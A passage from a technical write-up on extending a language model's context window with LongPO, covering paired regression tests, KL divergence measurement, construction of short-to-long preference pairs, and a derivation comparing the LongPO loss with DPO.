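The result depends on the number of flips, which can't be worked out from published averages. With the same two accuracies, $z$ would be about 6.5 if 1.00% of items flipped in one direction and 0.36% in the other, but about 1.6 if those figures were 12.00% and 11.36%. If 562 items had flipped in each direction, accuracy would have stayed the same and $z$ would be zero, even though 8% of the items had changed.

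*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons for language models in general. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, notes that sampling noise alone can often explain a two-point gap on a few thousand questions.

Researchers disagree about what flips mean when equal numbers go in each direction. Dutta and colleagues treat them as a warning in themselves, while Kübler and colleagues object that even an unchanged model produces some. In Kübler's tests, one compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 8.7% flips and no loss of accuracy, while another had 9.0% flips and a highly significant loss of 0.79 points. Whether the model got worse therefore depends on the direction of the flips rather than their number. But this company has promised its customers the same answers as before, so it should also limit total flips to somewhat above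 the rate from its two baseline runs.

Lucky guesses also produce flips. For questions with $k$ options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of items that go from right to wrong by luck as

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training. The first factor estimates the share of lucky right answers in the old model, and the second is the new model's error rate. In the MMLU example this comes to about 2.3%, leaving 1.7% of items as genuine losses. The estimate for lucky gains is the same, so the correction doesn't affect the difference between the two. It also assumes that the models guess independently. That is reasonable when each model writes out its reasoning with some randomness, as in the experiments of Harmon and colleagues, but less so when software compares option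 probabilities, since a slightly changed model will tend to repeat its old guesses. The correction would then remove too much.

### Turning the statistics into a pass mark

"No significant difference" is a poor pass mark, because almost any model can meet it on a small enough test. A better rule requires the whole plausible range of the loss to lie below a limit. With a one-sided 95% bound, the rule is

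$$\frac{b-c}{N}+1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}<\text{limit}$$

In the MMLU example, the left side is 0.64 + 0.38, or 1.02 points. The model would pass with a limit of 1.5 points and narrowly fail with a limit of 1. In a case this close, a company that had not set a limit in advance would be tempted to choose one that the model passes.

The test must also be large enough to detect the losses that matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. If 7% of items flip between right and wrong, the smallest detectable change is about 0.6 points on MMLU, 2.1 on Winogrande, 3.2 on IFEval and 5.8 on HumanEval. Longer answers flip more often. Dutta and colleagues found that 12% to 30% of answers flipped on GSM8K, a set of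 school word problems. If 20% flip on HumanEval, the smallest detectable change there is almost 10 points.

Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces noise in small tests. In a 164-question example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this reduces the paired standard error from 4 points to between 1 and 2. To save computation, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose score never changes when the original model answers them repeatedly with a little randomness. This removed 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, and kept most of the flips that compression caused. Dropping these questions is riskier when extending context, since training could erase a fact that the old model always got right, and the trimmed test would no longer include it.

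With several tests, the company also needs a rule for combining them. Kübler and colleagues propose three:

- The *pooled* test adds up $b$ and $c$ over all the tests. It works best when the loss is spread evenly, and large tests dominate it.
- The *max drop* test takes the largest value of $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ on any one test and simulates how large that maximum would be by chance. It is best at finding a loss confined to one ability.
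- *Fisher's method* combines the tests' separate p-values and falls between the other two.

Context extension often harms some abilities more than others. A collapse in coding could easily go unnoticed in a score pooled over 14,042 MMLU questions and 164 HumanEval problems, so the pass mark should include a limit on the largest drop in any ability or a separate limit for each one.

### Measuring KL divergence on short prompts

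Right-or-wrong tests cover only questions with known answers. The KL divergence between the old and new models can be measured on any prompt, including a vague request or a plea for advice. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside several hundred short prompts that resemble real use and don't appear in the training data.
2. Have the old model answer each one, sampling at temperature 1, which means drawing every token from the model's full distribution without adjustment.
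3. Feed each prompt and answer to both models, and record each model's next-token probabilities at every position in the answer.
4. Calculate the divergence at each position, add up the positions in each answer, and average over the answers.

For $M$ answers, where answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\sum_{v}p_{i,t}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{i,t}(v)}{q_{i,t}(v)}$$

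Here $p_{i,t}(v)$ is the old model's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_{i,t}(v)$ is the new model's. Dividing the total by the number of tokens rather than the number of answers gives a per-token average that depends less on answer length.

Putting the old model first in the divergence, the reverse of the order in the RLHF penalty, makes the measurement sensitive to lost behaviour. If the old model asks a clarifying question half the time and the new one only once in a thousand times, the divergence is about 2.8 nats, compared with 0.7 in the other order. The company can also sample answers from the new model and measure the divergence in the opposite direction, which better reveals behaviour that the old model never showed.

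It is safer to calculate KL from the raw model outputs at 32-bit precision. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that PyTorch's standard function, used at 16-bit precision on a model very close to its original, understated the average KL by 19% and gave impossible negative or infinite values for 30% of tokens. Storing only the most likely tokens saves a lot of space and loses little accuracy. For a model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) puts a full distribution at about 485 kilobytes per position and the top 60 tokens at 480 bytes. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) reports that the full vocabulary gave a KL only 0.3% higher, at the median, than the top 64 tokens with all the others grouped together.

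An acceptable value of KL is harder to set. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy held up while KL stayed below 0.01, and mathematics and code were more sensitive than other tasks. But that result comes from adding random noise to models, and a trained model with the same KL may have concentrated its changes in one kind of answer.

Felicio also found that KL figures from different prompt sets are hard to compare. Across 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models, the factor linking KL to the number of changed tokens varied fourfold with the model and the text. *Total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, had a much more consistent relationship to token changes. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was typically about 1.05 times the total variation, which makes total variation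 easier to interpret. However, Felicio didn't test models changed by further training.

The company could therefore use its own prompts to set a sensible limit. On those prompts, it could measure the KL between the old model and a version its customers have already accepted, such as a compressed one, and require the extended model's KL from the old model to be close to that figure. It should also read the answers to the prompts with the highest KL, since the average can be low even when a few answers have changed completely.

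### Controls

The first control is the original model with the new RoPE base and its weights unchanged. The company runs every short test on it. Any drop in scores comes from the changed position encoding, but training repairs part of that drop, so subtracting it from the final drop would not give the amount of forgetting. Measuring forgetting requires a second control, a copy of the model trained with the old base on short pieces of the same documents.

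The old and new models need the same prompts, chat template, system message, sampling settings, software and hardware. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's score on a set of behavioural questions varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so the two models should run side by side. The template matters especially with models trained on plain text, which may keep their knowledge but stop answering in the expected format. Saving the full answers lets the company distinguish wrong answers from those the scoring program could not parse.

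Models that can reason before answering need testing with reasoning on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and measured how often the model declined options that would expand its own resources. With reasoning on, it scored 1.2 points below a copy tuned only on correct advice, a difference within the noise, but the gap was 30 points with reasoning off.

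Repeating the evaluation with different sampling seeds shows how much one model's answers vary, and repeating the training with different seeds shows how much the result depends on the particular training run. McNemar's test doesn't account for variation between training runs, so a significant result means that this particular model got worse but doesn't show that the method will always make models worse. Several training runs at 128K tokens may cost too much, but two or three shorter runs would give some idea of the spread.

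Finally, the company should report results by input length. Most of the usual tests use prompts of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, but customers of a 32K model may well send 20,000. Separate results for inputs under 1K, from 1K to 8K and from 8K to 32K would show whether performance has regressed anywhere in the old window.

### Checking that the extension worked

A model that has hardly changed will pass every regression test, so the pass mark also needs a minimum gain on long inputs. RULER is a set of 13 mostly artificial tasks at lengths from 4K to 128K. They include finding planted facts in irrelevant text, following chains of variable assignments, counting words and answering questions. Because the same types of task are repeated at each length, RULER shows the length at which a model begins to fail. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averages 94 at 4K and 24 at 128K, according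 to Chen and colleagues. Results up to the old window length belong with the regression tests, and an average over all lengths would mix them with the results on longer inputs.

LongBench v2 is closer to real use. It has 503 four-option questions about long documents, conversations and code bases, with contexts from about 8,000 to 2 million words. Many questions require reasoning over the material as well as finding a passage. But the test is small, so if a quarter of the answers flip between right and wrong, it can reliably detect only gains of about six points or more.

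## Generating short-to-long preference pairs from the model's own answers

Once the tests are ready, the company needs pairs of better and worse answers to questions about long documents. People would be slow to write and rank these answers, so LongPO gets them from the model that the company wants to extend. The model answers each question twice, once after reading part of a document and once after reading all of it, and LongPO labels the first answer as the better one.

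The model's answer from the short input should usually be better than its answer from the long one. An aligned model has been trained almost entirely on short inputs, and extra text can reduce its accuracy even when it finds the information it needs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports a case in which a model could still retrieve the relevant evidence from a long input, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short version. Accuracy fell even when the extra text was only whitespace.

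### From a long document to a finished pair

The obvious way to make such a pair is to take a question about the whole document, extract the relevant passages, and have the model answer from those. The theory behind LongPO assumes an ideal extractor that collects everything in the document relevant to the question. No such extractor exists, and an imperfect one would sometimes miss a passage the answer depends on. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* approximates an ideal extractor by having the model recite the relevant evidence and then answer from a new, shorter prompt containing only that evidence. But the model still has to find all the evidence in the long document, which a model with a short window does badly.

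Chen and colleagues reverse the order. They pick the passage first and have the model write a question about it, so the passage should contain the answer. The procedure has six steps:

1. Take a document that is longer than 64K tokens and shorter than the target length. Chen and colleagues used books, arXiv papers and code from GitHub.
2. Cut it into chunks of up to 32K tokens and pick at most four of them at random.
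3. Show the model one chunk and have it write four questions, with some randomness in the sampling. Keep one of the four at random.
4. Give the model the chunk and the question. Its answer is the *chosen* one.
5. Give the model the whole document and the same question. Its answer is the *rejected* one.
6. Discard answers that are repetitive or "censored".

The model generates both answers with greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. "Censored" probably refers to refusals. If so, the finished data give the model almost no practice in declining requests.

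For example, the company's documents might include an office lease that is 110K tokens long with its attachments. The procedure picks a 20K-token chunk from the general terms and keeps the question "What must the tenant do to end the lease early?" A clause in the chunk requires six months' written notice and a fee of three months' rent.

| Part of the pair | Content |
|---|---|
| Short input | The 20K-token chunk, then the question |
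| Long input | The full 110K-token lease, then the question |
| Chosen answer | The tenant must give six months' written notice and pay a fee of three months' rent. |
| Rejected answer | The tenant must notify the landlord in writing. The lease does not mention a fee. |

The training data keep both the long and the short input because the loss evaluates the policy on the long one and the reference model on the short one.

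When a document supplies several chunks, Chen and colleagues put the questions into one conversation, so the model processes the document only once. Their 45K training samples at 128K tokens could therefore contain up to 180K pairs. Step 5 takes most of the computation. Reading 45K documents of 64K to 128K tokens once each means processing 3 to 6 billion tokens.

### Repeated rounds

After the first round, the extended model can make the data for a longer window. The paper describes each round's model producing the data for the next length, and its results table numbers the Mistral models as iterations 1 to 3. However, according to the notes that Chen and colleagues published with the models, the 256K and 512K versions both started from the 128K version, so there were only two rounds.

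| Extended model | Model that made the data | Training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 128K | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 45K |
| Mistral-7B, 256K | Mistral-7B, 128K | 16K |
| Mistral-7B, 512K | Mistral-7B, 128K | 2.5K |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 128K | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32K |

The same notes call the 256K and 512K models experimental and warn that they may not have been trained on enough data to converge. LongPO's results therefore provide little evidence about what would happen over many rounds.

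Chen and colleagues don't explicitly state whether the reference model changes between rounds. They write that the extended model becomes the new "short-context" model for the next round, and in their formulas the short-context model both generates the data and serves as the reference. Taken literally, this means the reference changes. Their released code has a separate setting for the reference, but the example command covers only the first round, in which the policy and the reference both start as the original Mistral.

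If the reference model changes between rounds, errors can accumulate. In the second round, the KL penalty would be zero for a policy that behaved exactly like the 128K model, no matter how far the 128K model had moved from the original.

The company can avoid this by keeping the original model as the reference in every round. Chunks of 32K tokens or less fit in the original window with a little room left for the question and answer, so the original model can also keep writing the questions and the chosen answers. Only the rejected answers need to come from the extended model. This should have little effect on quality, since at 32K tokens the original Qwen model averages 87.7 on RULER and the extended one 87.0.

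*LongVPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts short-to-long pairs to video. It does replace the reference model after its first stage, because in the second stage the reference has to assess answers given the full video, which the original model can't do well. This reason doesn't apply to LongPO.

### Questions with a different answer elsewhere

Suppose an amendment on the last pages of the lease raises the notice period from six months to nine. The chosen answer is still six months, which is wrong for the whole lease. If the model found the amendment when it read the full document, it would answer correctly, but the procedure would label that answer as rejected. Enough pairs like this would teach the model to rely on a single passage and overlook later corrections, though catching such corrections is one reason customers want a long window.

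LongPO adds to the risk by prompting the model for questions about "key themes and ideas across the entire document" when the model sees only one chunk. If the model reads chapter 3 of a book and asks about the book's main themes, the chosen answer covers only that chapter, while the rejected answer may well cover the whole book. Prompting for questions about a specific clause, event or function would be safer.

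To check for this fault, the company can have the model answer each question from each of the document's other chunks. For a 128K document in four chunks, that takes three more short prompts per question. If the model gives a real answer from another chunk that conflicts with the chosen one, the company should discard the pair. This check misses answers that depend on combining several chunks.

Huang and colleagues take similar precautions. They build each long video from separate clips, replace any clip that looks too much like the one the question is based on, and can use a language model to discard questions that other clips might answer. A company can't replace parts of a lease, but it can discard questions that other parts of the lease might answer. The fault would show up in the finished model on test documents where a late passage corrects an early one.

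### Rejected answers that are not worse

LongPO doesn't check that the chosen answer is the better of the two. When both are right, the loss still favours the chosen answer over the other, and the model learns from whatever differences remain, such as length or wording.

RULER scores give a rough idea of how often this might happen. On the question-answering tasks, the original Qwen model scores 58.7 at 32K tokens, 46.8 at 64K and 20.0 at 128K. Suppose that the answers in the pairs are right equally often, that every chunk has 32K tokens, and that the two answers are right or wrong independently:

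| Document length | Only the chosen answer is right | Only the rejected answer is right | Both right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 31% | 19% | 49% |
| 128K | 47% | 8% | 45% |

The real figures will differ, because a model that writes a question from a chunk can probably answer it from that chunk more than 58.7% of the time, and the two answers will tend to be right or wrong together. But documents near the lower limit of 64K clearly give a weaker signal, and the company could raise that limit.

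The problem grows in later rounds, because the model that generates the rejected answers now handles long documents better. The 128K Mistral model's score on the same tasks drops only from 65.8 at 32K to 61.0 at 64K. Under the stated rule, data for the 256K window can still include documents only slightly longer than 64K.

A grader can check how often the chosen answer is better by comparing the two answers in a few hundred pairs, shown in random order alongside the full document. If the chosen answer wins only slightly more than half the time, the data contain little real preference. The developer could then drop the pairs in which the grader rates the answers equal or prefers the rejected one.

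Huang and colleagues guarantee a bad answer by having the model answer from clips that don't contain the evidence. This takes little compute because the model never reads the long input, but its mistakes may differ from those it makes when reading a whole document. *OPSDL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids the labelling problem by reusing LongPO's chunks and questions in a method that needs no answer pairs.

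### Tasks with no short version

Some tasks, such as translating a document or checking that every use of a defined term is consistent, require the whole document. *SoLoPO* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a related short-to-long method, uses the term *compression rate* for the share of a document's information that a task requires. A question about one clause of a lease has a low rate. Translation has a rate of 100%, so its short and long inputs are the same and the model learns nothing from a short-to-long pair.

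LongPO generates each question from a single chunk, so its data contain few tasks that require evidence from several chunks. The RULER results are consistent with this limitation. Averaged over all lengths, LongPO raised the Qwen model's score on finding planted facts from 82.1 to 95.8, but its score on aggregation (word counting) only from 74.5 to 78.7. When the Mistral model went from 128K to 256K, its aggregation score fell from 71.6 to 69.1, while its fact-finding score stayed at about 97. Chen and colleagues leave aggregation out of their main comparison because current models struggle to count words. This difficulty could also explain the small gain, so these scores are only weak evidence of a fault in the data.

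Other long-context data have the same gap. *LongForge* (2026) examines 1,000 samples from each of seven instruction datasets and finds that the amount of evidence a question needs barely grows with document length. Most of the questions ask for one thing. In the dataset with the longest documents, the samples used only 2.5% of the text.

One remedy is to build each pair from several chunks. *Chunks as Arms* (2025) samples sets of chunks with a multi-armed bandit, a procedure that tries many options and returns more often to those that worked well. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it reports an average gain of 6.3% over its baselines in F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

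In their second stage, Huang and colleagues instead caption every scene of a long video, and a language model writes questions that require several scenes. The chosen answer comes from the full video, and the rejected one from an incomplete or irrelevant set of scenes. A company could do the same with summaries of a document's sections. But the chosen answers would then come from long inputs, so their quality would be limited by how well the first round of extension had worked, and they would no longer be examples of the original model's short-context behaviour.

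### The model's own mistakes as targets

The chosen answer can also be wrong about the chunk itself, and this is more likely with large chunks. The original Qwen model scores 71.0 on RULER's question-answering tasks at 4K tokens and 58.7 at 32K, so smaller chunks should give more reliable answers, though the questions will be narrower.

Huang and colleagues argue that an imperfect chosen answer still helps, because the model learns from the difference between the two answers. If both contain the same mistake, a loss that only compares them should do little to make that mistake more likely. But both LongPO and the method of Huang and colleagues also train the model directly to reproduce the chosen answer, including the mistake.

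Such mistakes matter less for the company's promise to its customers than they first appear to, because the original model would have made the same mistakes on the short input, so copying them is not a regression. They do, however, lower the quality of answers about long documents. This harm would grow over repeated rounds if each extended model wrote its own chosen answers, since a mistake reinforced in one round could become a target again in the next.

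Sampling the chosen answer several times, instead of relying on one greedy answer, will expose cases where the model is unsure, but not mistakes it makes every time. To find those consistent mistakes, the company needs answers it knows to be correct.

### Checking pairs against known answers

Sun and colleagues start from MuSiQue, a set of questions that comes with correct answers and the passages needed to reach them. For each question, they mix these passages with unrelated ones to make a short context, averaging 1.1K tokens, and a long one, averaging 7.5K. They don't need an extractor because they already know which passages matter.

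The model then generates 32 responses from the short context, reasoning step by step, at a temperature of 0.85. A program checks whether each response contains the known answer. Sun and colleagues randomly pick one correct response as the chosen response and one incorrect response as the rejected one. They discard any question for which all 32 responses were correct or all 32 were incorrect. This left 5,000 pairs. In one example, the question is when the institute that owned a newspaper called *The Collegian* was founded. The chosen response identifies the owner as Houston Baptist University and gives the year 1960, while the rejected one concludes that the passages don't contain the answer.

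| | LongPO | SoLoPO |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The model writes it from a chunk | MuSiQue supplies it |
| Long input | A real document | Needed passages mixed with unrelated ones |
| Chosen answer | From the chunk | From the short context, matches the known answer |
| Rejected answer | From the whole document | From the short context, doesn't match |

Sampling takes little compute because the model generates both answers from the short context. The code release, *Short-to-Long Preference Optimization (SoLoPO) for Efficient Long-Context Alignment*, builds the long contexts only after filtering the answers, so the model never processes a long input while making these pairs.

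Discarding unanimous questions changes the mix, however. If the model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly on each try, the question survives with probability

$$1-p^{32}-(1-p)^{32}$$

This is about 81% for $p=0.95$ but only 28% for $p=0.99$, so the data contain few of the questions the model already answers reliably. The check also accepts a response that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Sun and colleagues say that their data lack realism and diversity.

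They also come closest to comparing the two kinds of data. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LongPO's code on their checked pairs, it averaged 43.7 on six question-answering sets from LongBench, an earlier version of LongBench v2. The LongPO model that Chen and colleagues released scored 32.9, slightly below the original model's 34.4. Checking may not be the main reason for this large difference. One of the six sets is MuSiQue itself, and the test prompts used the same template as the checked training data. The tests also stayed within 32K tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues had trained their model for 128K. To isolate the effect of checking, someone would have to train on the same questions and documents with and without it.

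For a company, the main expense is getting known answers for its own documents. Checking the model's answers against them is most worthwhile when errors have serious consequences and the known answers already exist in another form. For example, a contracts database may list the notice period for every lease, and a code base may come with tests that a program can run. Known answers are much less useful for open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. Much of what the company wants to keep there is tone and format, and the original model's unchecked answers are a better record of those.

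Before paying for known answers, the company could have people check 300 chosen answers against the full documents. If 15 were wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take 2.5 points. With a rate that low, the company could probably use unchecked pairs for most of the data and save the known answers for questions about dates, amounts and obligations.

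## Writing the preference loss with a short-to-long KL constraint

The company could train on its short-to-long pairs with ordinary DPO, giving both the policy and the reference model the whole document as input. LongPO differs only in giving the reference model just the excerpt.

### From ordinary DPO to the LongPO loss

Call the long input $x_L$, the short input $x_S$, and the original model $\pi_0$. On a long input, the penalty behind DPO is

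$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x_L)\,\|\,\pi_0(y\mid x_L)\big]$$

In the lease example, the original model reads all 110K tokens and answers that the lease doesn't mention a fee, so this penalty makes it costly for the policy to mention the fee. Chen and colleagues therefore let the original model read the excerpt instead:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x_L)\,\|\,\pi_0(y\mid x_S)\big]$$

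This is the *short-to-long constraint*. Their justification imagines an ideal reference model $\pi^*$ that handles any length equally well, and assumes that

$$\pi^*(y\mid x_L)=\pi^*(y\mid x_S)=\pi_0(y\mid x_S)$$

The first equality means that the rest of the document makes no difference to a perfect reader, which is false whenever another part changes the answer, as the amendment to the lease does. The second means that the original model is already perfect on the excerpt, so any mistake it makes there becomes part of the target. Both equalities also apply to the whole distribution over responses, including their wording. A good reader of the full lease might point out that a schedule at the end defines "rent", and under the constraint, that is a departure from the target.

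The new loss then follows by the same route as DPO. The objective for one long input is the average reward minus the penalty. KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so both terms fit under one average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(y\mid x_L)}\Big[r(x_L,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x_L)}{\pi_0(y\mid x_S)}\Big]$$

Now define a distribution that multiplies each of the original model's short-input probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

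$$\pi^+(y\mid x_L)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y\mid x_S)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x_L,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x_S)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x_L,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Solving this for $\pi_0(y\mid x_S)$ and substituting it into $J$ makes the reward cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x_L)\,\|\,\pi^+(y\mid x_L)\big]$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^+$. If every answer earned the same reward, the best policy, given the whole document, would answer exactly as the original model does when given the excerpt. Under ordinary DPO, it would answer as the original model does when given the whole document.

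Taking logarithms in the definition of $\pi^+$ gives the reward that a policy implies:

$$r(x_L,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_L)}{\pi_0(y\mid x_S)}+\beta\log Z$$

Both answers in a pair share the same long and short inputs, so $Z$ cancels as it did for DPO, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LongPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_L)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x_S)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_L)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x_S)}\right)\right]$$

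The algebra holds for any fixed distribution in place of $\pi_0(y\mid x_S)$, so it doesn't require the assumption of an ideal reference. We need that assumption only to argue that the excerpt-based answers are a good target.

The substitution also saves computation, which is the reason Huang and colleagues give for using it with video. Their reference model scores an answer from one short clip instead of the whole film. For text, four 32K-token chunks need about a quarter as many token comparisons as one 128K-token document. Both answers are fixed before training, so the company can calculate the reference probabilities once and store them with the data.

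### A worked example

Suppose the original model assigns these log-probabilities to the two answers about the lease. The numbers are invented, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| | From the excerpt | From the whole lease |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer (six months' notice and a fee) | −20 | −45 |
| Rejected answer (notice, no fee) | −50 | −25 |

The *margin* is the number inside the sigmoid. Before training, the policy is the original model, so on the whole lease it also assigns −45 and −25. DPO compares these with the same two numbers and gets a margin of zero:

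$$0.1\,\big[(-45+45)-(-25+25)\big]=0$$

LongPO compares them with the excerpt column:

$$0.1\,\big[(-45+20)-(-25+50)\big]=-5$$

The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, which starts at 0.69 for DPO and 5.01 for LongPO. LongPO should start near 5 when the two inputs lead the model to very different answers, though a developer used to DPO might mistake this for a bug.

The next table follows the policy as it learns. The *push* is $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the pair's gradient.

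| Policy's log-probabilities on the whole lease (chosen, rejected) | DPO margin | DPO push | LongPO margin | LongPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45, −25 (start of training) | 0 | 0.50 | −5 | 0.99 |
| −30, −35 | 2.5 | 0.08 | −2.5 | 0.92 |
| −20, −50 (matches the original on the excerpt) | 5 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −15, −95 | 10 | 0.00005 | 5 | 0.007 |

By the third row, the policy gives these two answers the same probabilities on the whole lease as the original model gives them on the excerpt. DPO has almost stopped training on the pair. LongPO has a margin of zero, so its gradient weight is still half the maximum, even though its constraint is exactly satisfied for both answers. A penalty that computed the KL divergence directly would have no gradient at this point, and would pull the policy back if it moved further.

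A margin of zero also doesn't require the policy to match the original model. Log-probabilities of −60 and −90 would give the same margin, although the chosen answer would then be far less likely than under the original model.

### Why the reference changes the strength of a pair and not its direction

The pattern in the table is general. Write $G$ for the policy's gap between the two answers, and $R$ for the reference model's gap:

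$$G=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_L)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_L)$$

$$R=\log\pi_0(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y_l\mid x)$$

The input $x$ is the whole document in DPO and the excerpt in LongPO. Both losses are then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(G-R)\big)$$

In the example $R$ is −20 for DPO and 30 for LongPO. It depends only on the frozen original model, so it stays the same however much the policy changes. The gradient is

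$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(R-G)\big)\,\nabla_\theta G$$

Here $R$ appears only inside the sigmoid, which sets the size of the update. The direction comes from $\nabla_\theta G$, which contains no reference term. For a given pair and policy state, DPO and LongPO therefore move the weights in the same direction, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one on the long input. Their updates differ in size and in when they become negligible.

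Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, derive this gradient for ordinary DPO and describe the reference model as a "data weight adjuster". (The appendix to the paper that introduced the method, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), prints the chosen and rejected terms in the opposite order inside the sigmoid. Anyone who copied that version would push hardest on the pairs the policy had already learned.)

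LongPO is therefore equivalent to DPO with a handicap for each pair. Its margin is the DPO margin minus

$$\beta\,(R_{\text{short}}-R_{\text{long}})$$

which is 5 in the example. Other losses use a similar handicap. SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the margin, but uses the same constant for every pair and divides each log-probability by the length of the answer. *SoLoPO* criticises LongPO on the ground that its substitution doesn't carry over to other preference losses, and it is true that SimPO has no reference model whose input one could swap. But a developer could calculate the handicap from the original model beforehand and subtract it in any loss that has a margin.

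The handicap is nearly always positive in the first round of data. The chosen answer comes from the excerpt, so the original model usually assigns it a higher probability given the excerpt than given the whole document. The rejected answer usually has a higher probability given the whole document. The short-to-long constraint therefore strengthens the training updates on almost every pair, although one would expect a constraint to weaken them.

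This is a drawback when the label is wrong, for example when the rejected answer correctly gives the amended notice period of nine months. Given only the excerpt, the original model gives "nine months" a very low probability, so the pair looks just like the worked example. The initial push away from the right answer is 0.50 under DPO and 0.99 under LongPO. The largest handicaps go to the pairs whose short and long answers disagree most, including those whose excerpt left out something important. Discarding conflicting pairs therefore matters more with LongPO than with ordinary DPO.

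### How far this explains retained short-context behaviour

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of short-context performance to an improper or missing constraint. They report that their LongPO model keeps its short-context scores, while a DPO model trained on the same pairs with the same settings, but without the short-to-long constraint, does not. If the two runs differed only in what the reference model read, the difference in results must come from how the loss changed the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses.

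The difference between the two losses' gradients explains quite well why LongPO gives better answers than DPO on long inputs. DPO measures the policy's improvement against a reference model that handles long documents badly, so a modest improvement counts as a large margin and the gradient from that preference pair shrinks early. LongPO trains the policy to separate the preferred and rejected answers as widely as the original model does when it reads only the short excerpt.

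The retention of short-context behaviour is harder to explain this way. Neither loss includes the policy's answers to short inputs, so any protection of them must be indirect. If training on long inputs harms behaviour on short ones, a method that updates the policy more strongly on nearly every pair should do more harm.

The derivation relates the policy to $\pi_0(y\mid x_S)$ only at the optimum, and only when the reward is finite. LongPO always labels the short-input answer as the winner. When each pair has one fixed winner, widening the gap between the two answers always reduces the loss, so the reward implied by that gap has no upper limit. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites earlier findings that DPO does poorly on near-certain preferences and needs extra regularization. In LongPO, the small learning rate and single pass through the data do more than the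 loss to keep the gap finite.

The pushes could still affect retention through the balance *between* pairs, because each update averages several of them. Compare the lease pair with one whose two answers differ mainly in wording, so that the original model's gap is 2 from the excerpt and −2 from the whole document:

| Pair | DPO, start | LongPO, start | DPO, at match | LongPO, at match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
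| Gap of 30 from excerpt, −20 from document | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| Gap of 2 from excerpt, −2 from document | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

"At match" means that the policy's gap on the whole document equals the original model's gap on the excerpt. At that point, DPO pushes the wording pair about sixty times as hard as the lease pair, while LongPO pushes both equally. Perhaps DPO mainly learns differences of style later in training, and this also affects short answers. But that would not explain short-context losses early in training, when DPO pushes both pairs equally.

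There is some evidence that changing how strongly each preference pair pushes the model can affect the result. Pan and colleagues trained a model with DPO or SimPO, then ran DPO from the original weights with the trained model as the reference. This second run differed from ordinary DPO only in how strongly each pair pushed the model. It scored about 2.5 points higher on average than the first run on two tests of chat quality. The new reference already favoured the chosen answers, as the original model does when it reads the excerpt. Pan and colleagues also report that SimPO, which has no reference model, carries a greater risk of catastrophic forgetting. However, their training sequences had at most 4,096 tokens and their tests measured gains in chat quality, so the results don't show that a better reference protects older abilities.

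To separate the possible explanations, the developer can calculate the handicap for every pair, shuffle the handicaps randomly among the pairs, and train with the shuffled values. This keeps the average starting margin the same but makes each pair's handicap unrelated to its excerpt. If the model keeps its short-context behaviour equally well, then that behaviour did not depend on matching each answer to the original model's reading of the excerpt. A trial on 64K documents would take less compute than one at full length.

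Chen and colleagues also report a run that adds the constraint to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the argument about pushes does not apply to that run. SFT has no reference terms to swap, so the constraint must be a separate term, presumably a computed KL divergence. That term has its own gradient and can pull the policy back, so it may well behave differently from the constraint inside the preference loss, despite having the same name.

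### Several questions about one document

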